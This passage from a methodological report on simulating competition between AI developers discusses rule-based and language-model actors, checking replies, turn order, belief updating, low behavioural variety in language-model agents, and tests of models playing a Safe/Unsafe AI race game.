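After an incident, the planner adds money to Orion's safety budget every month, in shrinking amounts. Dave and colleagues write that the response decays, but the safety share itself never falls, because none of the planner's four rules moves money out of safety. The share settles near 35% and stays there unless further incidents push it higher, up to a limit of 70%. A real company, by contrast, might cut its safety budget again after a quiet year.

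The language-model planner receives a description of the same incident, its severity and category, the headlines, and any loss of customers. It might return "much_more" for safety and "less" for R&D, or it might leave the budget unchanged and give a reason, such as a rival's recent gains.

The two planners also keep track of the incident differently. The rule-based planner carries a number forward from month to month. The language model's prompt keeps the incident on the list for one month and in the headlines for two. After that, the prompt includes it only if the model's recent notes mention it. How long the model keeps responding to the incident may therefore depend on what it wrote in a two-sentence memo.

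The prompt also omits the three-month average. If a language model's request for more safety spending produces only a small change at first, the model might increase its request again and overshoot. Comparing runs with and without a sentence about the delay in the prompt would show whether this happens.

### Checking answers and sending corrections back

The Stanford program checks that each reply is valid JSON. If it is not, the program resends the same prompt, up to three attempts in total. Barai and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory use rule-based components that also check the content of an answer and can send back a correction.

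In these designs, the language models and the rule-based components are separate parts of a parallel discrete event simulation. They can run on different computers and send each other events, each with a scheduled time. A simulation engine called Simian ensures that the events take effect in the right order. One event might prompt a language model to make a decision, and the next might trigger a rule-based component to check it.

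*Scalable, Rule-Based, Parallel Discrete Event Based Agentic AI Simulations* (Barai, Eidenbenz and Santhi, 2025) applies this to five robots that start at the corners of a pentagon and try to meet. In each step, a rule-based component calculates the best meeting point, and a small language model chooses each robot's next position. The robots have different speed limits, from 10 to 30 units per step. The prompt includes the limit and an instruction to check the answer against it, but 32% of the moves were still too long when no other component checked them. With checking switched on, the rule-based component measures each move and can query the model again or substitute a correct position, which eliminates the oversized moves.

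The second simulation has five cars on a three-lane road. A language model plays each driver and chooses actions from a list, such as staying in its lane or moving to the middle one. The rule-based component determines whether a lane change is safe and then calculates all the positions. In one sample reply, the driver is at position 6 and the model wrongly describes a car at position 3 as ahead. The lane change it chooses is still on the list, so checking only the answer would not catch the error in the reasoning.

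In the other Los Alamos paper, Barai and colleagues used the method for sorting, multiplication and searching a network. They divided each problem into small steps, checked the steps and let the language model try again after a mistake. To sort a list, for example, the model repeatedly picked out the smallest remaining number. Overall accuracy was 68%, compared with less than 23% when the models had to solve the whole problem alone, even with a second chance.

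We can't tell how much of this gain came from checking, because the method also split the problems into easier steps and used ordinary code for some of the work, such as adding up the partial results of a multiplication. The checker also needed the right answer to each step, so a program could have solved these problems without a language model.

This limits the method's use in a simulation of AI competition. No program can determine the correct safety budget for a company that has just had an accident, but a program can check whether a decision is allowed. In the Stanford model, a funder can't spend more than it has, venture capital firms can't fund OpenCore, and the regulator must wait three months between interventions. A program could enforce each of these limits and return a message identifying the one the answer broke.

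The checker should reject only answers that break the simulation's limits. If it also rejected safety budgets that seemed too low, the language model would have to keep answering until its budget matched the modeller's view. Such a planner would cost more to run than a rule and be no more informative. The correction sent to the model should name only the broken limit, because a suggested answer would influence its next choice.

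### Leaks, turn order and fallback actions

The simplest leak occurs when the code puts hidden information in a prompt. Dave and colleagues argue that their separation of ground truth rules this out, so they don't need to audit each run. That is reasonable for direct leaks, but a programmer could later add a field to the prompt without noticing where its value comes from. A quick test is to save the simulation's state, change one hidden number, such as a rival's true capability, and generate the prompt again. The two prompts should be identical.

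Some of what a developer sees also comes indirectly from ground truth. The program produces the list of users' needs by adding random noise to the customers' true needs and then ranking them. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 divided by the square root of the developer's market share, which is about 0.09 for a developer with 30% of the market and 0.22 for one with 5%. The noise deliberately shrinks as market share grows, because a company with more customers should know more about them. But if it were much smaller, the prompt would reveal almost exactly the true needs that are supposed to stay hidden. A modeller should therefore list every visible quantity that comes from a hidden one and justify how much it reveals.

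**Turn order** can change a result even when every actor follows the same rule. In the two-developer race at the start of this report, both companies choose at the same time, and B wins after four rounds. Suppose B moves first in each round and A can see the move before it chooses. A is then behind from the first round, so it goes Unsafe every time, and the companies tie when both reach six in round 4.

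The Stanford model avoids this problem among developers by showing each one only the history up to the previous round. If developers could read announcements that rivals had just made, the last to plan would know about five announcements and the first would know about none. The order still matters between different types of actor, because customers react to an accident in the month it happens, while the developer can't respond until the next. A developer can therefore lose a large part of its market before it can apologise or raise its safety budget.

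Dave and colleagues chose this order to match how information flows in reality. The order is plausible for a scandal, but a company can often respond to a minor fault before its customers notice. Researchers could test the order by letting developers make a second, emergency decision after a critical incident and seeing whether the main result changes. Where no order is more realistic than another, the program can shuffle the actors each round.

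The engine that Barai and colleagues use guards against a related fault that can occur when parts of a simulation run in parallel. A later event can finish first and change a number that an earlier event still needs. For example, a fast reply from a funder could raise a developer's budget before the program has calculated that month's research. Conservative engines delay later events until earlier ones have finished, while optimistic engines detect the error and recover from it.

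A **fallback action** is what an actor does when every attempt to get a valid reply has failed. In the Stanford model, a developer keeps its last budget, a funder divides its money evenly, and the regulator uses its rule-based plan. None of these is neutral; for example, an even split gives the weakest developer as much as the leader, and the regulator briefly becomes a rule-based agent.

A single failure can also affect later months. Suppose Orion's reply fails in the month after a critical incident, so the company keeps its safety budget at 15% and writes no new memo. By the following month, the prompt no longer lists the incident, and the only remaining signs of it are the headlines and the lost customers. The language model might then respond weakly or not at all, and a reader of the results could easily mistake this for a strategic choice.

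Dave and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of calls in each run ended in a fallback, and they reran any simulation with a higher rate. If failures were spread evenly across actors, they would affect fewer than five of the 240 developer plans in a run. The average effect is probably small, but failures may not be evenly spread. A month with many incidents and announcements produces a longer prompt, which could make an invalid reply more likely when the decision matters most.

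The program prints a line on the screen for every fallback but does not save a count with the results, so the saved files don't show whether the failures came at important moments. A modeller should store each failed reply, the fallback used and the month in the same file as the decisions. The modeller could then easily repeat the analysis without the affected runs, or try a different fallback, to see whether the conclusion changes.

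## Giving actors different beliefs and strategies

Two simulated developers might both skip their safety checks, one because it thinks accidents are rare and the other because it wants to beat its rival whatever the risk. If a regulator publishes data showing that accidents are common, only the first has a reason to start running the checks. A simulation can show this difference only if it stores each developer's beliefs and goals separately.

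### Information, beliefs, goals and decision style

An actor's information is what it has seen, its beliefs are what it takes to be true, and its goals are what it wants. Its decision style is how it turns these into an action, for instance how quickly it reacts to bad news. The table shows how a modeller could vary each in the two-developer race.

| What differs | Rule-based developer | Language-model developer |
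|---|---|---|
| Information | The rule reads the rival's position, or doesn't | The prompt includes the rival's position, or omits it |
| Beliefs | A stored number for the chance of an accident, such as 30% or 60% | A sentence giving that estimate, or private notes from earlier rounds |
| Goals | One weight on winning and another on avoiding accidents | A persona that describes what the company wants |
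| Decision style | A threshold, such as going Unsafe when one step behind or only when two behind | Instructions on how to decide, or a different underlying model |

Rules set a developer's estimate of the danger, its goals and its speed of reaction exactly. Prompts are less precise, because a persona such as "a cautious, safety-first company" could change all three at once. The language model also has assumptions from its training data, such as how often AI accidents happen, which the modeller can't read or delete. Private notes add unplanned differences, because two developers with identical prompts can write different notes in the first month by chance, and each then receives its own notes in the next prompt.

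The rules of the Stanford evaluation-market model vary goals and decision style for some actors but not for others. Corporate funders favour developers with a large market share, while venture capital firms favour those whose share is growing. But government and foundation funders score developers with the same formula, although Dave and colleagues describe one as safety-oriented and the other as concerned with the health of the ecosystem. Customers who rely on experience are likely to switch once their satisfaction falls 0.06 below what they expected, while the threshold for cautious companies is 0.20.

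The rule-based developers all use the same planning rules with the same numbers. After an accident, a developer with a safety-oriented profile makes the same budget shift as one with an aggressive profile. The developers differ in their starting capabilities, budgets and priorities, but their profiles affect only how fast they revise their beliefs.

### How the Stanford developers revise their beliefs

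Each developer has a belief about every benchmark, stored as six weights that add up to 1, one for each capability. These beliefs start as the benchmark's true weights plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on each weight. Every month, the program compares the developer's published score with the score that its beliefs predict, and changes each weight:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (actual score − predicted score) × capability

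It then replaces any negative weight with zero and rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again. The learning rate is 0.20 for developers with aggressive or competitive profiles, 0.10 for those with safety-oriented or responsibility-oriented profiles, and 0.15 for the rest.

Suppose there are only two capabilities, and a developer has 0.6 in reasoning and 0.3 in coding. It believes a benchmark weights them equally, so it expects a score of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. The actual score is 0.54, which is 0.09 higher.

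| | Learning rate 0.20 | Learning rate 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning weight before rescaling | 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.09 × 0.6 = 0.5108 | 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.09 × 0.6 = 0.5054 |
| Coding weight before rescaling | 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.09 × 0.3 = 0.5054 | 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.09 × 0.3 = 0.5027 |
| Reasoning weight after rescaling | 0.5027 | 0.5013 |

The reasoning weight rises because the developer is better at reasoning, which makes reasoning the more likely explanation for an unexpectedly good score. But it rises very slowly. If the score contains no noise, the true weights must be 0.8 and 0.2, since 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. If capabilities and the score stayed the same for 40 months, the fast learner's reasoning weight would reach only about 0.57 and the slow learner's about 0.54. That difference is smaller than the 0.05 of noise in their starting beliefs, so the starting noise matters more than the learning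 rate in this example.

Even with more time, the developer would never learn that the true reasoning weight is 0.8. The rule always adds to the two weights in the ratio of the capabilities, here 2 to 1. Once the weights reach that ratio, at 0.667 and 0.333, rescaling cancels every further change, even though the developer's predictions are still too low.

When a developer scores better than expected, its beliefs generally shift towards its own mix of capabilities. Such scores should be common because the evaluator publishes only a developer's best result so far, which means random noise can raise a score but never lower it. Even a developer with correct beliefs would therefore tend to start thinking that benchmarks reward whatever it is already good at. The effect may be small in the full model, where capabilities change every month, but anyone who reuses the rule should check for it.

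Another rule makes beliefs more alike. The program treats OpenCore's open models as revealing something about the benchmarks. Every month, it closes part of the remaining gap between each other developer's beliefs and the benchmarks' public weights. The fraction it closes is 0.30 times OpenCore's market share, so a 10% share closes 3% of the gap. In the example above, this would raise the reasoning weight by 0.009, more than three times as much as the fast learner's own update. After 40 months at that share, about 30% of the original gap would be left if nothing else changed the beliefs.

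All of this happens whether rules or a language model plans for the developer. The program uses these beliefs to direct most of the developer's research, so six developers could build different capabilities even if the language model gave all six the same answer every month. In a language-model run, a reader could easily attribute this variety to the language model.

Keeping beliefs in a rule makes them easy to control. A modeller could give every developer the same starting beliefs and learning rate, run the simulation again, and see how much variety disappears. But the rule covers only beliefs about what benchmarks reward. A developer may also have views on whether a rival will keep its promises or how dangerous its own shortcuts are, and the Stanford model leaves the language model to infer these from the prompt.

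### Evidence that language models vary too little

Research on simulated people suggests that language models supply less variety than modellers need. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 prominent simulations from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their results with data or published findings on people, and all fourteen checked average behaviour. Only nine checked how much behaviour varied, and seven of those found less variation than among people.

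The other two are weak counterexamples. Wu and colleagues count GenSim, a platform by Tang and colleagues with about 100,000 agents, as comparable to human data. In one table they also list another group's study of online echo chambers as comparable, but elsewhere in the paper they say that group never compared the study's variation directly with real data.

In one guessing game, each player picks a number, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Many people choose 50, or 33, which is two-thirds of 50. GPT-4's choices peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's did, but it chose the numbers in between far less often. A modeller who compared only the most common answers would have missed this difference.

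Surveys show a similar pattern. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. According to Wu and colleagues, ChatGPT's answers were close to the real ones on average but varied much less. The same statistical analysis also sometimes led to opposite conclusions when applied to the simulated and real answers.

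Whatever role a prompt assigns, a language model tends to act like a typical person, a behaviour called the "average persona". Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025) distinguish two causes in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*. Models learn to predict text, which favours common views. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, and La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) found that this training narrowed the range of behaviour in several openly available models. It can also make a model too agreeable, so that simulated people avoid conflict and settle on a polite consensus.

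The smaller variation among language models could matter a great deal in a simulation of AI competition. Players of Intelligence Rising broke treaties in secret, but a model trained to be agreeable might rarely do so. Pham and colleagues also found that people varied more than language models in an AI race, a setting closer to the subject than a survey of voters.

The review by Wu and colleagues supports the general claim that models' behaviour is narrower, but it doesn't give a single measure of how much. Wu and colleagues selected papers from leading conferences and highly cited work, so the review may not represent the field. The newest models it names in the nine studies that checked variation are from the GPT-4o generation, released in 2024. Current models could vary more or less, so a modeller would have to test the one in use.

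Too little variety among actors spoils the answers to some questions but not others. Wu and colleagues suggest asking whether the question would still make sense if every actor behaved like the average one. A question about whether average safety spending rises or falls after a new law would pass this test, but one about a race that a single reckless company can set off would not. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If a language model plays all five as the typical, careful developer, the simulation will never produce that race.

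### Do organisations vary less than people?

A defender of these simulations could reply that most of this evidence is about individuals. In the Stanford model, the language models play organisations, such as a company's strategy team or an investment committee, not customers. Organisations might well be more alike than people are, because committees average out personal quirks and rival companies face the same investors, customers and news.

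The strength of this reply depends on how much colleagues resemble each other. Suppose people's views on the right safety budget have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each company adopts the average view of a 25-person team. If colleagues' views are unrelated, the companies' budgets will have a standard deviation of only 10/√25 = 2 points. But companies hire people who share their outlook. If the correlation between colleagues' views is 0.3, the figure becomes

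10 × √(0.3 + 0.7/25) ≈ 5.7 points

so the companies keep more than half of the variation found among individuals. A founder with unusual views and firm control could make the differences larger still.

The review by Wu and colleagues does not test the reply, since it uses variation among people as its standard. Taillandier and colleagues also discuss the problem in terms of human populations. A direct test would compare simulated developers with real ones facing similar situations, but outsiders can't see how real developers divide their budgets. Researchers could instead use public decisions, such as how long companies delayed a release after a safety problem, although the cases would be few and not quite alike. Until someone makes such a comparison, the reply is a reason to doubt that the findings on individuals apply fully to companies, but it is not evidence that a language model produces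 the right amount of variety among them.

### Four ways to add variety

Richer personas, the most obvious way to make agents differ, have had disappointing results. Yang and colleagues (2024) simulated a social network with about a million agents, combining real user data with demographic and personality details. The agents' behaviour still varied less than people's, and they were more likely than people to follow the crowd. Wu and colleagues describe an evacuation simulation in which personas produced differences between groups, but the individual agents moved in surprisingly similar ways.

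Taillandier and colleagues report that agents tend most strongly toward an average persona when a prompt gives only a label, such as a person's age and job. Longer life stories change the wording of an agent's replies more than its decisions. Strong instructions to be distinctive may turn an agent into a caricature. For example, a simulated developer whose prompt calls it "aggressive" might cut safety every month, even after an accident that would alarm any real company.

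*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) argues that the whole set of personas should match the population, since a collection of individually plausible personas can still be biased. This makes sense for customers, because surveys can supply the right proportions. There is no such survey of frontier AI developers, and there are too few of them to sample.

Dave and colleagues gave their developers fictional names so that the language model could not draw on a real company's reputation. Real names would probably make the developers behave more distinctively, but the differences would come from whatever the model had learned about each company, including out-of-date news and marketing. A modeller would find it very hard to tell a company's strategy from its public image.

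**Models from different vendors** can behave more differently from each other than copies of one model given different personas. Stanomir, Badiu and Chicu (2026), in *Will Regulation Break the Algorithmic Cartel?*, put GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 in the same simulated market for 1,000 rounds. In each round, every model chose between a cooperative option and an aggressive one that undercut the others' prices. The market went through a stable period, a recession, a period that rewarded following the majority, and a period with fines for aggressive choices. Stanomir and colleagues report that the models had distinct "strategic personalities" and that the more aggressive ones earned more in the long run.

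All four models faced the same payoffs, so different starting positions can't explain the differences between them. But a choice between two options is much simpler than a developer's monthly plan. The models also differ in ability, and a weaker model that misreads the payoffs could appear to have an unusual strategy. Wu and colleagues warn that populations built from several models can still concentrate on a few strategies.

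The variety may also change when vendors update their models. In repeated games where each player can cooperate or betray the other, Fontana and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were very forgiving, while Llama 3 was more exploitative. If a modeller chose Llama to play a cooperative company, the company could therefore become more exploitative after an upgrade.

Even when the models differ, there is no reason to expect their differences to match those between real AI companies. The modeller would also have to rotate the models among the simulated companies, to separate each model's habits from the advantages of the company it plays. With four models and four companies, that takes four arrangements, each run several times.

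**A higher sampling temperature** makes a language model choose less likely words more often. But Wu and colleagues found reports of low variation at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, so raising the temperature does not solve that problem by itself. Arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose a model answers Safe with probability 90% and Unsafe with probability 10% at temperature 1, so the odds of Safe are 9 to 1. At temperature T, the odds are 9^(1/T) to 1. At 1.2, they are about 6.2 to 1, so the chance of Unsafe rises only to about 14%.

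More importantly, it rises to 14% for every developer. Temperature makes each actor less predictable without making the actors differ from one another. At a high temperature, any company may occasionally make a reckless choice, but none will be consistently reckless month after month.

**Beliefs set by rule** let the modeller directly control how the actors' beliefs differ. In the two-developer race, A could start with the belief that one in ten unsafe projects ends in an accident, and B that six in ten do. The program could store these beliefs as 1 accident in 10 imaginary past projects for A and 6 in 10 for B, then add real cases as they occur. If both developers then see three accidents in five projects, A's estimate rises from 10% to 4/15, or 27%, while B's stays at 9/15, or 60%. They still disagree after seeing the same evidence, as real companies might.

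The program would then put each developer's current estimate in its prompt. This guarantees that the developers receive different beliefs, but they may still act alike. To check, the modeller can change only the estimate in the prompt and compare the replies. If an estimate of 60% leads to no more caution than one of 10%, a rule could turn the estimate into a minimum safety budget, and the language model could decide the rest.

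Giving actors different beliefs and strategies is the most useful of the four remedies for AI developers, because critics can see the differences and change them. However, a modeller who chose how the developers disagree can't count that disagreement as a finding, only its consequences.

### Measuring how much actors differ

Actors can behave differently in a single run even if they have the same strategy. In a Stanford run that used Claude Opus 4.6, developers spent between about 10% and 44% of their budgets on safety. But their shares already ranged from 10% to 30% at the start, and they had different accidents during the run. Language models also give different answers to the same prompt by chance. Any of these could produce a wide range of safety shares among developers that make decisions in the same way.

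A better test puts every actor in the same situation. The modeller saves the market at one point in a run and writes the same monthly prompt for all six developers, changing only what is supposed to make them different, such as the persona or the beliefs. The language model then answers each prompt ten times. From these 60 replies, the modeller calculates:

- the within-actor variance, which is the average variance across repeats of the same actor
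- the variance of the six actors' average replies
- the between-actor variance, which is the second figure minus one-tenth of the first

The subtraction is needed because averages of ten replies would differ slightly by chance even if all the actors were identical. The share of the variation that comes from differences between actors is the between-actor variance divided by the sum of the between-actor and within-actor variances.

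Here are two invented sets of results for the safety budget, both with a standard deviation of 4 points across repeats of the same developer.

| | Average safety share of each developer (%) | Between-actor variance | Within-actor variance | Share from the actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar developers | 19, 20, 21, 21, 22, 23 | 0.4 | 16 | 2% |
| Different developers | 11, 16, 20, 22, 26, 31 | 48.8 | 16 | 75% |

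If each of the six similar developers replied once, their budgets would typically span about 10 points. Nearly all of that spread would be chance, even though it would look like six different strategies. By the same calculation, raising the temperature is a poor remedy because it mainly increases the variance within each actor, which lowers the share that comes from differences between actors.

With only six actors, the estimate of between-actor variance will be rough. To check whether the variance could be due to chance, the modeller can shuffle the developers' names among the 60 replies several thousand times and count how often the shuffled data give a variance at least as large. Repeating the test in several situations also helps, because developers that agree in a quiet month may disagree after an accident. Four situations would take 240 calls, as many as the developers make in one 40-round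 run.

When an actor chooses from a list, as the regulator does, the modeller can instead count how often pairs of replies disagree. If replies from different actors disagree 40% of the time, and replies from the same actor disagree 38% of the time, the actors are nearly interchangeable.

Differences can also fade during a run. Taillandier and colleagues propose a Dynamic Homogenization Index to track this:

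index = 1 − (variance between actors now / variance between actors at the start)

The index is 0 if the actors are as different as they were at the start, 1 if they have become identical, and negative if they have moved apart. The Stanford developers' starting safety shares are 15%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 10%, which have a variance of 60. If the variance fell to 15 by the last month, the index would be 0.75.

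Taillandier and colleagues propose the index without measuring it in any simulation. They also suggest that actors may slide back towards the average persona in long runs, as summaries of summaries gradually replace the original role. The Stanford design should reduce that risk, because every prompt repeats the persona and includes notes from only the last two months. Competition can force real companies to copy one another, so a high index would not prove that the personas had faded. Repeating the saved-situation test with prompts from early and late in the run would help to distinguish fading personas from the effects of competition. If the developers still respond differently to the same late situation, competition has probably made them act alike in the run. If their replies have become similar, the personas may no longer have much effect.

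None of these measures gives the right amount of variety, and nobody has the data to set a target for AI developers. Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers whose actors vary too little limit their claims to broad patterns in the group and avoid precise figures or stories about individual actors. A modeller can also treat the amount of disagreement as unknown and try several values. For example, all the developers could first believe that the chance of an accident is 40%, then hold beliefs between 30% and 50%, and finally between 10% and 70%, with the average always at 40%. If a disclosure rule makes the race more dangerous in all three cases, the result doesn't depend on how much these developers disagree about the risk. If the rule makes the race safer when they agree but more dangerous when they disagree, the modeller should report both results and the level of disagreement at which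 the effect reverses.

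## Checking that the actors understand the game and are not led by the prompt

A simulated developer that skips its safety checks every month may be taking a calculated risk, may have lost track of who is ahead, or may be acting on a hint in its prompt. Its replies look the same in all three cases, so the modeller has to test for each explanation separately.

Pham and colleagues included such tests in their 2026 study of language models in AI races. They argue that before calling any of a model's choices strategic, a modeller should check that the program applies the rules correctly, that the model can follow the game, and that its choices stay the same when only the prompt's wording changes.

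### A race with known payoffs

The game is the one Fernández Domingos and Han used with people. The two companies have the same moves and speeds as developers A and B in the earlier example, but each round also pays a small income that depends on both companies' choices.

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company plays Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Company plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

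The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average and no player knows which round will be the last. The company that is further ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and companies that are level share it.

A company that wins or ties may suffer a setback, which wipes out its prize and its income. The probability of a setback is again the maximum risk times the share of Unsafe rounds. A company that loses the race keeps its income, however often it played Unsafe. The maximum risk is 10%, 60% or 90%, and the players know which value applies.

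Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A company that also plays Safe throughout earns 9 × 1 + 50 = 59. If it plays Unsafe in k rounds, with k at least 1, it wins the whole prize and its expected earnings are

(109 + 1.4k) × (1 − maximum risk × k/9)

| Unsafe rounds out of nine | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
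| One | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| All nine | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |

Always playing Unsafe nearly doubles the company's earnings at the lowest risk and cuts them by about four-fifths at the highest. At 60% and 90% risk, playing Unsafe once earns far more than always or never playing it, because the company wins the whole prize and adds little risk. At 10% risk, the company earns between 109.2 and 109.6 for any number of Unsafe rounds from one to nine.

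If an actor can't work this out, we can't say that it chooses a level of risk. If it plays Unsafe in all nine rounds at 90%, it may be reckless, or it may have missed that each Unsafe round adds to the risk. The calculation is also harder in a real race, where the rival may copy an Unsafe move and draw level again.

### Testing whether a model can follow the race

Pham and colleagues wrote 41 short test questions, or probes, about the game. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, several versions of these questions and collected 685 answers.

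| What the probe asks for | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The income from one round | 100.0% |
| A rule of the game | 97.4% |
| The result at the end of a race | 53.3% |
| The current state of the race | 37.0% |
| The state after a further move | 22.2% |
| An expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could repeat the rules almost perfectly but usually failed to apply them to a race in progress. Its overall score of 59.1% obscures this failure because the easy questions raise the average. Arithmetic was part of the problem, since accuracy was 75.6% when the prompt included the verified result of a calculation and 52.1% when it did not.

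Rewording had a smaller effect. Of 41 pairs of questions with the same meaning, 12 produced different answers, but only three of those had one right answer and one wrong one. All three concerned the state of the race or its final result. Reversing the order of the answer options made no difference in any of the seven pairs tested.

There is no standard pass mark for such a test, but the length of the simulation can help in setting one. If an actor misreads its situation in 5% of rounds, and the errors are independent, 37% of nine-round races and 87% of 40-round races contain at least one mistaken decision. The program still stores the correct positions, but a mistaken move changes what every player faces next.

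The study did not run the test on the seven newer models whose strategies it compares. This is a serious gap, because Pham and colleagues say a model should pass the test before anyone interprets its behaviour. The newer models may well do better than Qwen, but the study gives no scores for them.

The same method would work in a larger simulation. A modeller could save one month's prompt and ask the language model which developer is leading, how its own safety budget changed, and what it would lose from a second incident. The program already holds the answers, so ordinary code can mark the replies.

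### The same game in different words

A model that understands the race should make the same choices when only the description changes. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen in two ways.

One test added a card to the prompt that listed how each pair of moves would affect the player's income, progress and risk in the current round. The rules already implied everything on the card. The share of Unsafe choices was 60.8% in 30 races with the card and 52.0% in 30 races without it. The 95% intervals overlap, so the difference is uncertain. Average earnings barely changed.

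If the effect is real, the card's contents may explain it. Unsafe yields 1.4 more in the current round, whatever the rival does. A card that shows this gain in every row but omits the value of the prize could make Unsafe look better than it is over the whole race. A modeller who supplies calculations should therefore include long-run ones.

The other test presented the game through eight stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. The model never played Unsafe in a story about technology, at any level of risk, but did so up to about 33% of the time in other stories with identical rules. Six of the stories led to different behaviour from an abstract version of the game when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe.

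The two effects are partly mixed in this result because the meaning of the letters alternated with the repetition number. The model also failed the comprehension questions for this version, with only 12.5% correct on updating the state. Pham and colleagues therefore treat the result as a sign that wording affects the output and draw no conclusion about strategy from it.

They also compared two ways of measuring such effects. When they asked for one new decision at a saved point in a race, results differed by up to 16.7 percentage points between stories. When they let whole races run, results differed by up to 34 points, since each changed move alters the next prompt. The two figures measure different things, but a modeller who tests only single decisions could miss much of the effect on a full run.

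### Seven models compared with theory and people

The main comparison used two small models from OpenAI, three Gemini Flash models from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each model played two-player races against a copy of itself. Pham and colleagues compared the models with an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread by imitation, and with the people in the earlier experiment.

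The table gives the share of Unsafe choices that the evolutionary model predicts, and the shares for the five language models with published figures at each risk level. Each of those figures comes from only ten races.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
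| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The two OpenAI models hardly responded to the risk, while the Gemini models became more careful as it rose. None of them showed the predicted collapse of Unsafe play at 90%, and neither did people. In a planned comparison, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% levels. Their evolutionary model fitted the human data best with weaker imitation and more frequent random exploration. A language model's departure from the theory therefore does not necessarily mean that it has misunderstood the game.

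Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. Its average Unsafe rate of 33% across the three risk levels suggests that it also played Safe at 60%. In a nine-round race between two identical players, playing Safe throughout earns each of them 59. Playing Unsafe throughout earns each of them (9 × 2 + 50) × (1 − maximum risk), which is 61.2 at 10%, 27.2 at 60% and 6.8 at 90%. Opus 5 therefore appears to have chosen the better option for the pair at each level.

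At 60%, the evolutionary model predicts that almost everyone plays Unsafe and ends up with 27.2 instead of 59. Opus 5 avoided this outcome, but it played against itself, so it never met a rival that exploited its caution. Before using it in a mixed market, a modeller would have to test it against other models and fixed strategies.

#### Similar averages, different behaviour

Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. These similar rates mean little, because people and GPT-5.4-nano reacted to different things. Pham and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict each player's next move from five facts, such as the risk level and the gap between the players. The opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano.

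The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 was 51%, close to the human figure, even though it played Unsafe only 22% of the time. These weights can be misleading. Opus 5's figure was 43% only because both copies respond to the risk level in the same way, which makes the opponent's last move a clue to the risk. This may also partly explain Sonnet 5's figure.

The human results also need careful reading. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 338 people recruited online, 44% of them from South Africa, and did not require experience running a company. Their best-supported finding is that players copied their opponents. When a player had just played Safe and the two players were level, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 80% higher if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The evidence for the paper's title effect, that of falling behind, is weaker. The effect is just significant when the analysis includes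 each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). Neither analysis was part of the original plan, and neither shows cause and effect.

People also varied more than the models. Pham and colleagues grouped 760 sequences of moves by similarity and found eleven groups. All eleven included people, while Opus 5 appeared in only two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. But this compares 340 different people with 60 repeats of each model under the same prompt, and one person who played 60 races might also be predictable. The comparison is fair for a modeller who plans to use one model for every company, but it is weaker evidence of what language models can do in general.

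### Races with three to five players

With more players, the income in each round depends on how many choose Safe. If k of N companies play Safe, a Safe company earns

4 / (k + 1.5(N − k)) − 1

and an Unsafe company earns

1.5 × 4 / (k + 1.5(N − k))

For two players, these formulas give the same four numbers as the earlier table. Pham and colleagues ran 180 races with three, four or five copies of the two OpenAI models.

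| | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |
| Income per round if everyone plays Safe | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

The last row, which follows from the formula, shows why we can't attribute these results to more competition. If every company plays safe, each earns a little per round with three players but loses money with five. The prompt also gets longer as players are added. To isolate the effect of the number of rivals, a modeller would have to adjust the benefit or the cost to keep income per company the same.

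The effect of an actor's position in the race is similarly hard to identify. Without a persona, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 33% of decisions when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which looks like a response to falling behind. With a risk-seeking persona, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues point out that Unsafe moves are faster, so a company that often plays Unsafe is more likely to be leading. The lead could therefore be a result of Unsafe play rather than its cause. Placing the same actor first, level and last in otherwise identical saved situations would show whether position itself changes its choices.

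### Prompts that lead the actor

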